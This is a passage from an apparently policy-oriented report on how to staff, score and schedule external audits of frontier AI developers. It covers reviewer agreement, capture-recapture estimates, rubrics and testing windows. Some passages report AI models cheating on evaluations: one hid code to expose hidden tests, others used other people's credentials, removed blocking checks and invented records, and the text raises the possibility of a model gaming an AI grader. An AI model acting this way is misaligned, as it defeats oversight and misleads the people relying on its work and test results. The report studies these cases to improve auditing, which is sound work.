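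The 2014 data also suggest that reviewers on the same committee were not fully independent. After removing each reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the remaining variation came from qualities all the reviewers recognised, and half from one reviewer's own opinion. That would give a single score a reliability of 0.50 and the average of three a reliability of 0.75, but the committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.50 and 0.55 consistent, but 0.50 is the reliability of one reviewer's score, while 0.55 is the correlation between averages of several. A correlation of 0.55 between averages would imply a reliability of about 0.29 for a single score, close to the figures for grants.

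One possible explanation is that reviewers influence each other when they discuss a paper, so their scores agree more than separate judgements would. Auditors can guard against this at no extra cost by recording each reviewer's score before any discussion.

Consistent scores can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. Among the papers accepted in 2014, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citation counts seven years later.

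Adding reviewers does not reduce a bias they all share. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Even if a single answer had a reliability of only 0.4, the average of 16 would have a reliability of 0.91. But all 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they may have shared an idea of what counted as automating a job. The average of three outsiders' answers would have been noisier but a better check on such shared biases.

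### Estimating what everyone missed

If two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of the flaws that exist. Its 10 flaws would then be about half of the total, so the system would have about 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain unseen.

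In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces its use in software to a 1972 proposal to plant artificial defects in a program and count how many the testers found. If testers found 8 of 10 planted defects and 12 real ones, the estimate would be about 15 real defects in total. Critics replied that planted defects were much easier to find than real ones, which makes the estimate too low. A year later, another researcher replaced the planted defects with a second tester.

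Shared blind spots also make the estimate too low. If the system in the example had another 20 flaws that neither team could see, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 20. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 flaws, and each team has a 0.6 probability of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 0.1 probability of finding each of the 20 hard ones. Each team finds 14 on average, and about 7.4 are in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 26, so the teams would think that six flaws remained when about 19 did.

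Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. Most versions tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The authors recommend a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Two audit teams can therefore treat a small overlap in their findings as a useful warning that they have missed problems, but they should not report a large overlap as evidence that they have found nearly everything.

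The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, they will find few flaws in common even when they have missed very little. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. The two NeurIPS committees raised ethics flags on 23 and 22 of the 882 papers, with three in common. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of 169 papers that deserved a flag, although the committees flagged only 42 between them. Both committees may have missed most of the problems, or many of the flags may have been unjustified. Auditors should confirm each flaw before counting it.

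They also have to decide when two findings are the same flaw. If the teams in the first example described two of their six common flaws so differently that nobody matched them, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 30. In the NASA data, two people merged duplicates in the inspectors' lists before anyone did any calculations.

When people use a model millions of times, how often they encounter an unseen flaw may matter more than how many such flaws exist. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. It builds on the Good–Turing estimator from 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If eight kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance of a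 new kind in the next session would be about 0.8 per cent. At that rate, about 8,000 of a million sessions with real users would involve a kind of failure that the testers never saw.

A tester who recalculates this figure after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will often stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. On real sessions with coding agents, it gave tighter limits than simple versions of the older estimator.

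The method requires test sessions that resemble real use, or that differ from it in a known way, so auditors can learn little from it about a determined attacker or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. It also treats all failures alike. A 0.1 per cent chance might be acceptable for new kinds of formatting error but not for new ways of helping someone make a weapon.

### Covering more fields

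Claims about a frontier model may involve biology, computer security, the behaviour of AI agents and how a company makes decisions. Suppose an audit covers three fields with six reviewers, and each reviewer finds a flaw in their own field with probability 0.5 and in another field with probability 0.1. Six specialists in one field would find 98 per cent of the flaws there but only 47 per cent in each of the others. Two specialists from each field would find 84 per cent in all three, or 75 per cent if nobody had time to look outside their own field.

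For usability tests, Nielsen (2000) advised recruiting three or four people from each group when testing two groups of users, and three from each when testing more. He thought observations from different groups would overlap enough to allow smaller numbers in each. His groups were kinds of customers, not experts, so the advice is only a rough guide for an audit. Followed literally, it would mean nine reviewers for three fields. An auditor with four good reviewers should probably assign two to each of two fields and report that it did not examine the others.

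When one organisation lacks the expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that it hire subcontractors or form a consortium with others. Developers often divide the work instead by inviting specialists separately. For example, METR and SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol in different fields, so a reader could learn almost nothing about what either had missed by comparing their findings. If some duplication is possible, the designer should assign a second team to the part of the claim where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

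### One large team or several small ones

Members of one team usually share tools, test questions and a leader with strong opinions about where to look. Dividing reviewers into several teams makes it less likely that they will all miss the same problems, but each new team needs its own agreement, accounts and introduction to the system.

An invented example shows how these effects compete. Suppose six reviewers are divided into teams, and there is a 0.7 probability that a team's methods can reveal a given flaw, independently of the other teams' methods. If the methods can reveal it, each reviewer on that team finds it with probability 0.5.

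| Arrangement | Flaws found if set-up costs nothing | Flaws found if each team loses one reviewer's time to set-up |
|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 69% | 68% |
| Two teams of three | 85% | 77% |
| Three teams of two | 89% | 73% |

More teams are always better if there is no set-up cost, but with a realistic cost, two teams do best in this example. The advantage of having several teams disappears if they use the same methods, because they are then effectively one team with more administration. This may be nearly the case when separate organisations run the same public benchmarks on the same filtered version of a model.

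Members of a single team can combine clues, with one person following up an odd result that another noticed, and the table leaves out this advantage. Two teams can get much of the same benefit if they work separately and compare notes only after each has written down its findings. This also gives them independent lists for a capture–recapture estimate. For most audits with six or more reviewers, two teams that work this way seem better than one. With three reviewers, splitting up would leave too few people in each team to do the work.

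Charnock and colleagues also expect some on-site audits to need several evaluation organisations, though their reason is that no single one may have all the necessary expertise. Each extra team strengthens the security objection to outside access.

### AI agents as readers

A company's internal records can be far too long for any human team to review. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had to reconstruct what hundreds of AI agents did over several days. Charnock and colleagues report that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

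An AI agent can read every record, but a thousand copies of one model are a poor substitute for a thousand reviewers. The copies share nearly all their blind spots because they have the same training. If a model fails to detect some kind of misbehaviour, running it again will rarely help. In the earlier example, where half the flaws are invisible, the copies would soon find all the visible flaws and then nothing more. Models from different developers might share fewer blind spots, though they are trained on much of the same text.

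People can check the agents by reading a random sample of the records that the agents did not flag. If agents read 100,000 records and flag 500, and people then read 300 of the others and find no problems, they can be 95 per cent confident that problems occur in no more than about 1 per cent of the unflagged records, which could still be nearly 1,000 records. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, they would have to read about 3,000 records and find no problems. This method works only for problems that a person would recognise in a single record.

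Li and colleagues offer a more formal version of the same idea. Their method can use an AI judge's labels for most sessions, correct them with a smaller number of trusted labels, and still keep its statistical guarantee. So AI agents can greatly extend what a few reviewers cover, provided that the audit sets aside human time to measure the agents' mistakes.

### Team sizes in recent audits

Published accounts give little information about how many people did the work. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outsiders had with 13 models but gives the number of people for only one. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it is only a starting point. The figure for METR's team at Anthropic in October comes from comments by security companies that Global Security Mag collected.

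| Audit | People | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, attacks on part of Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR and Redwood Research, incident investigation at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | "A small number" | Six days on site | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR, employee-level access at Anthropic, October 2026 | 6 | Not stated | Global Security Mag |
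| Microsoft AI Red Team, GPT-5, 2025 | More than 70 | Several weeks | miclchen |

The largest team was also the least independent, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. The count of 70 experts also doesn't show how many hours each of them worked. One person found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, so even a tiny team can be worth having if its task is narrow and its access is good.

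Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, one of the security specialists in Global Security Mag's collection, argued that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He said that large banks have teams of resident examiners, while METR's six researchers would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and would leave much unread. He called the arrangement a pilot. Krell sells security services and didn't estimate how many people would be enough, but he is right about any claim that covers the whole company. His objection is much weaker against a claim about one safeguard, which six people could examine thoroughly. Other specialists in the collection welcomed the arrangement, mainly because of the access it gives.

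### Too few qualified evaluators

Many audits are small because few people are available to do them. In September 2026, Business Standard reported that METR had about 35 employees and was struggling to hire researchers. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was a lack of talent, not money. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and had secured commitments of about $71 million over six months, enough to pay about 140 people the top salary for a year.

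Six people at one company is about a sixth of METR's staff. If METR also placed six each at Google, Meta and OpenAI, it would need 24 people, more than two-thirds of its staff. Few would be left to build new tests, and building a test takes specialists a long time.

The shortage also makes published reviews less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. METR's *Featured Research* page lists six reviews done in partnership with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, four of which concerned only Anthropic. If METR has a blind spot, it may well have affected all six, so a reader who counted them as six separate checks would be overconfident.

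Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a fall in quality. They propose an accreditation programme with several grades and endorsements for specialities, which would help a developer or regulator identify a qualified biologist or security expert outside the best-known groups. But accreditation could also make auditing more uniform if every new auditor learned the same methods from the same few organisations. To avoid this, the programme could test whether candidates find flaws and let them choose their methods.

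## Writing the rubric and scoring against it

A rubric is the written criteria and scale that reviewers use to turn evidence into a judgement. Without one, each reviewer applies their own standard, and readers can't tell whether "adequate" safeguards means the same thing in two audits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that evaluators should develop a rubric with experts in the subject and state what an answer must contain to reach each level of the scale. This advice was written for grading a model's answers, but it also applies to reviewing a company's records and procedures.

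### Building a criterion

A rubric starts from the claim the audit will test. Suppose the claim is that a company followed its release rules for one model, and those rules require managers to deal with safety warnings from staff before release. A poor criterion would be "The company takes safety warnings seriously (1 = poor, 5 = excellent)."

Reviewers can't observe seriousness, so one might give a 4 because the company has a good written policy, and another a 2 because an engineer complained in an interview. Neither knows what separates a 3 from a 4, or what to do if the company refuses to hand over the warnings.

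A better criterion describes something reviewers can check: "Before the release, someone with the power to delay it answered every serious safety warning in writing." The rubric would define a serious warning as one that, if correct, would mean the model failed the company's release conditions. It would also give an example of each grade and state the evidence reviewers need before awarding it.

| Grade | Example | Evidence required |
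|---|---|---|
| 3 | Managers answered every warning before the release | The full log of warnings, the dated replies, and interviews with at least three people who raised warnings |
| 2 | Managers answered every serious warning in time but two minor ones a week late | The same as for a 3 |
| 1 | One serious warning had no reply until after the release | The warning and the release record |
| 0 | Several serious warnings had no reply, or managers told staff to withdraw them | The warnings, or messages and interviews that support each other |

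A high grade needs more evidence than a low one. A single document can prove that managers ignored a warning, but reviewers have to know that the log of warnings is complete before they award a 3. They can ask people who raised warnings whether theirs appear in it.

The rubric also needs a rule for missing evidence. Evidence may be missing because nobody raised a warning, the reviewers ran out of time, or the company withheld the log. These cases should have separate labels, such as "not applicable", "not examined" and "withheld". If reviewers skip a criterion when the company withholds evidence, the company can improve its result by hiding its worst records. One solution is to cap the grade at 1 and publish the company's reason for refusing, so that readers can judge whether the cap is fair.

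A stopping rule sets how much reviewers read. Without one, a suspicious reviewer may keep searching until a lapse turns up, while a trusting one may stop after five warnings. The rule might be to read every warning if there are 30 or fewer, and a random 30 otherwise. If managers answered all 30 in a random sample, reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about one in ten of all the warnings went unanswered. When reviewers use a sample, they should say so in the report.

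Each criterion takes time, so a short audit has time for only a few. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post in which the French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which results would change what somebody does next. A rubric designer can ask the same question and drop any criterion whose grade could not affect the audit's conclusion.

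### How a scoring rule can decide the result

Reviewers who agree on all the facts can still get very different results, because someone has to decide how to count the awkward cases. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on one such decision.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of completing a task from how long the task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

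METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task did not allow, instead of solving the task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
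| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about the same length, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the reviewers exclude those attempts. Depending on the rule, tasks of this length could therefore be beyond the model's horizon, within it or exactly on it.

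Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model completes as instructed, which is what most users want to know. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success probably overstates that ability, because real projects rarely contain a hidden file with the answer.

Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve, this rule makes it look better than it is. In METR's case, the rule also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer to begin with. As a result, the upper end of the confidence interval is more than five years of full-time work.

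METR considered none of the three figures robust. It also noted that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Any attempt in which METR missed cheating counted as a success under all three rules.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites the same problem in METR's earlier test of GPT-5.4, where the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. The playbook calls for evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

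Auditors can also write down the main rule before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose the rule that gives the answer they expected, perhaps without noticing. They should still publish the results under the other reasonable rules, as METR did, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of rule.

When an auditor stops a test can also affect the result. The playbook cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which performance improved by up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. An auditor who stops at that point should report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

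### Rubrics in use

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a rubric for the policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. It has seven criteria, which address three questions:

- Would the framework work if the company followed it? (credibility and robustness)
- Will the company follow it? (feasibility, compliance, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and autonomy)
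- Can outsiders check? (transparency and external scrutiny)

These criteria break down into 21 indicators, such as whether the framework includes safety margins and whether third parties audit how the company implements it. Reviewers give each criterion a grade from A to F.

The criteria are more useful than the grades. A framework gets a B if it "mostly" satisfies a criterion and a D if it "partially" satisfies it, and reviewers could easily disagree about which applies. Each grade also combines how well the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A company that worked hard on a framework with major gaps might deserve a B for effort and a D for the result. The paper acknowledges that the grades may be hard to tell apart. An auditor could keep the seven criteria and write a concrete example for each grade.

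The authors also recommend grading each criterion separately, because a single overall score would hide important differences. For instance, a company can make its framework very feasible by promising almost nothing. The framework should then get a good grade for feasibility and a bad one for credibility, and averaging the two would hide its lack of credibility.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives each company an overall grade. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for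 an A, 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+) and Mistral last with 0.33 (F).

Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. This makes use of their expertise, but two reviewers who agree on all the facts can still give different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how often that happened.

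Small differences in the final grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. If one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one domain, it would probably have kept its C+. Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. xAI fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI stopped answering the survey. A fall that large probably reflects something real about the company, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of it does.

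Missing evidence also made companies harder to score. In the governance domain, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at these companies. The Future of Life Institute says that it is difficult to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. An auditor with access to internal records could be much better at telling such companies apart and checking their reports.

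Reviewers can also apply a rubric to an audit report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every report cover six subjects: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Reports should also justify their methods and state assumptions and limitations.

The authors scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, giving each up to two points per item. The reports did fairly well at describing what the evaluators had tested, averaging 1.25. On access, seven reports got one point and none got two. Only three got any points for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure how fully a report describes the work, not the quality of the work, so a report could get full marks for review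 by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

OpenAI's playbook also lists what to report, including the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget and the checks for distorted results. It is more detailed than *Audit Cards* on these technical points, but it leaves out who paid the evaluators and who could change their text. An evaluator who followed only the playbook could write a technically excellent report that gave readers no way to judge its independence, so the two lists work best together.

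### Measuring agreement

Designers can test a rubric by having two reviewers apply it to the same evidence and comparing their grades. The percentage of items on which the reviewers agree is the obvious measure, but it can be misleading.

| | Second reviewer: adequate | Second reviewer: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: adequate** | 70 | 10 |
| **First reviewer: inadequate** | 10 | 10 |

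Suppose two reviewers agree on 80 per cent of the safeguards, and each grades 80 per cent of them adequate. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If they had handed out the same grades at random, both would have said "adequate" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases and "inadequate" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would have agreed on 68 per cent.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

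κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved only 37.5 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. The table shows that they agreed on only 10 of the 30 safeguards that at least one of them called inadequate.

The problem is worse when flaws are rare. The two NeurIPS committees flagged only three of the same papers for ethics. They agreed on 96 per cent of the papers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11.

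A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each grade is. If both reviewers had called half of the safeguards adequate and still agreed on 80 per cent, kappa would have been 0.60. Auditors should therefore also publish the table of counts. For a scale with several grades, they can use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between A and B as less serious than one between A and F.

A low kappa shows that the grade depends heavily on who gives it. To find out why, the audit's leader can ask the reviewers what evidence they used for each grade they disagree about. If they relied on different documents, the rubric should specify what everyone has to read. If they interpreted the same document differently, the description of the grade is probably too vague. If they understand the rubric the same way but disagree about how much a flaw matters, better wording won't settle the disagreement,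 so the report should give both views.

After changing the rubric, reviewers should test it on new items, since they have already discussed the old ones. High agreement does not prove that a rubric is good, since any two people would agree on whether a company has published a safety framework.

All of this requires reviewers to grade separately. Alaga and colleagues describe a Delphi study, which combines separate grading with discussion. Reviewers first grade alone and write down their reasons. They then see the combined grades and an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can change their grades. This lets a reviewer who missed an important document correct the mistake, and the original grades can still be used to calculate kappa.

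The paper warns that reviewers may move towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best argument. Asking reviewers to explain every grade change in writing would make this easier to notice. A full Delphi study also takes longer than many audits allow. An audit of a few days could keep only the first step, in which reviewers grade separately and give written reasons.

### What a fixed rubric misses

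A fixed rubric lets auditors compare different companies, or the same company at different times, but it limits the audit to problems that somebody thought of in advance. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system found weaknesses that nobody had known about, so no rubric could have listed them.

OpenAI uses both approaches in its own alignment tests. It runs fixed tests on each new model to track known problems, and gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for new ones. These agents change the task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When the agents find a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the problem and builds a new test for it.

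OpenAI also found some evidence that fixed tests remain useful when a model suspects that it is being tested. Models that did better on one test tended to do better in real use too, although they did not behave the same way in both settings. This supports using such tests to compare models more than it supports using a score to predict how often a model will misbehave. The findings are OpenAI's own account of its models.

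An external audit can divide its time in a similar way. With six reviewers, four might work through the rubric while two investigate whatever looks suspicious. The investigators should start without seeing the others' grades, so that they don't just look in the same places. Their findings belong in a separate part of the report, because adding a new criterion halfway through would make the scores impossible to compare with earlier ones. However, a company should not get a good overall grade because the rubric left out its worst flaw, so the rubric can include a rule, written in advance, that any confirmed flaw above a certain severity limits that grade.

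How auditors should divide their time between fixed criteria and open investigation depends on the claim they are checking. Auditors checking whether a company followed its release rules can spend most of their time on fixed criteria, because the rules are already written down. Checking a claim that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour takes far more open investigation. Fixed tests also lose value as auditors reuse them.

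### Criteria written by the developer

Developers often supply the criteria for their own audits. The Frontier Model Forum describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders work within the developer's framework and check whether the developer's tests were sound and its conclusions follow from the evidence. METR applied OpenAI's own threshold when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement.

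Scoring a company against its own rules is reasonable if the claim is that the company followed them. It can also expose serious mistakes. The forum gives the example of a test meant to measure knowledge about dangerous pathogens that might instead measure general microbiology.

But a company can pass such an audit by weakening the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger limits. An auditor who checked only whether a company obeyed its current rules could give it the same grade before and after such a change.

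Auditors can give separate grades for whether the company followed its rules and whether the rules are good enough. They should also name the version of the rules they used and list any changes since the last audit. The grade for the rules themselves is harder to justify, because there is no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists setting risk criteria among the field's unsolved problems. An auditor who has to choose a standard should explain the choice so that readers can disagree with it.

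Developers can still help write the criteria. They know their systems best and can point out when a criterion is ambiguous or requires a record that doesn't exist. The auditors should invite these comments before they begin scoring, make the final decision themselves and publish any changes they accept.

### Scoring with AI graders

Auditors increasingly use AI models to grade long answers or records of what an agent did. The International Network recommends giving the AI grader a detailed rubric and comparing its grades with human grades on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders and measuring how well they agree.

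Simple agreement is especially misleading when violations are rare. If 5 per cent of the records contain a violation, a grader that marks every record as clean will miss every violation but still agree with human reviewers 95 per cent of the time. Its kappa will be zero. A random sample of 100 records would contain only about five violations, too few to measure how often the grader misses them. The auditors should therefore also test it on a separate set with many known violations.

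Auditors should not use the model under audit, or a close relative, as the only grader, because it might have the same blind spots. The audited model might also write its answers to influence the grader. No source describes GPT-5.6 Sol doing this, but a model that hides code in its submissions to reveal secret tests could plausibly try it. Human reviewers should read some of the highest-scoring answers as well as the failures.

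The network allows evaluators to improve a rubric after seeing early results if they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the scores. For prompts and other test settings, it recommends tuning on one set of items and reporting results from another. It suggests 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation as a starting point. The same separation makes sense for an AI grader's rubric, since auditors who keep adjusting it until it matches the human grades on one sample will overestimate how well it works on the rest.

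This guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It excludes tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also warns that evaluators who automate their grading may start to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they meant to measure. For example, an AI grader can quickly count how many warnings received a reply. It is harder to judge whether the replies dealt with the warnings, and an auditor may need to ask the engineers who raised them.

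## Fitting the audit into the release schedule

The pre-release window is the time between the auditors' first access to a model and the model's public release. Auditors rarely choose its length, but it largely determines which methods they can use.

OpenAI began external testing of some of its older models well before release. In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, it began recruiting outside experts to test the model. Outsiders started testing GPT-4o about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI did not say how long any one tester had access. In September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview and finished three days before the release.

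miclchen collected these figures, and those in the table, from system cards and evaluators' reports. The weekday counts include the first and last day and ignore public holidays.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time stated | Weekdays | Original document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 | METR's report |
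| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 11 or 15 | System card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 17 | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | 5 at most | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | System card |
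| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week | 5 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | System card |

The two figures for o3 agree if the system card counted working days. GPT-5 had the longest window in the table. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, but sent OpenAI preliminary results after 17 weekdays. It is unclear whether METR's access continued after that.

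Some evaluators had less time for testing than the table suggests. US CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The table also leaves out models with no published figure, so it may not represent the whole industry.

Two other companies have reported longer windows. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), based partly on companies' survey answers, lists the longest continuous access any outside evaluator received. It was more than three and up to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. Neither company named its evaluators, so the figures are hard to check. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5, more than two and up to three weeks, fits METR's account.

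Windows could still be very short later in 2026, as with SecureBio's four business days for GPT-6 Astra.

### What the European code and AEF-1 call for

The usual benchmark for these windows is 20 business days, or four weeks. It appears in both the European Union's code of practice and AEF-1, but neither makes it a fixed minimum.

Appendix 3.4 of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires that evaluation teams have time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. How much time is appropriate depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives the example that 20 business days or more "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

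Charnock and colleagues overstate the code in their paper on access when they write that it requires 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer can argue that a shorter period suits a particular risk and method, so a five-day window does not prove a breach, but the developer should have to explain why five days were enough. The work listed in the appendix ends with analysis, so auditors who spend all 20 days on that work still need time to write their report and deal with the developer's comments.

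AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, states that evaluators often need 20 business days or more to complete their work "when assessing substantially novel systems". This supports asking for four weeks with a new flagship model, but gives a developer little reason to allow that long for a minor update.

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires a developer, in addition to running its own tests, to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need. "Independent external" means that they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and that the developer does not control their conclusions.

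The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources under Appendix 3.4. It may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their express permission.

The appendix has two exceptions. One applies if "the model is a similarly safe or safer model pursuant to Appendix 2". To qualify, the model must pass a comparison with an earlier model whose risks the developer has grounds to consider acceptable:

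- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- On suitable lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the earlier one, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, and has no other reason to believe, that would point to a material increase in risk.

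A smaller, weaker version of an existing model could easily qualify for this exception, but a flagship that clearly beats its predecessor at biology should not be exempt from the audit of biological risk. The exception's weakness is that the developer makes the comparison, using quick tests and the differences it already knows about, so it can miss the unknown differences that an outside audit is most useful for finding.

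The other exception applies if developers "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The code gives "a public call open for 20 business days" as an example of such an effort, and developers must also promptly notify any evaluators they identify. If the search fails, they must still consider the uncertainty that the lack of independent external evaluations may add when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

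A developer that follows both examples has to plan well ahead, because a public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not including the time needed to negotiate a contract and write a report.

The think tank interface recommends a stricter rule that makes outside assessment the default and allows an exemption only when a four-week search has failed. This would prevent a developer from using its own comparison to avoid an outside check, but it would also take up scarce evaluators' time on models that add little risk.

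### How auditors spend their time

Running the tests is only part of the time an audit takes. In 2024, UK AISI estimated that its lightest, fully automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, with some manual work to draw out a model's abilities, would take one to two weeks. The most intensive tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials of how much a model helps people, could take several weeks.

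The table below gives invented plans for an audit of one dangerous ability.

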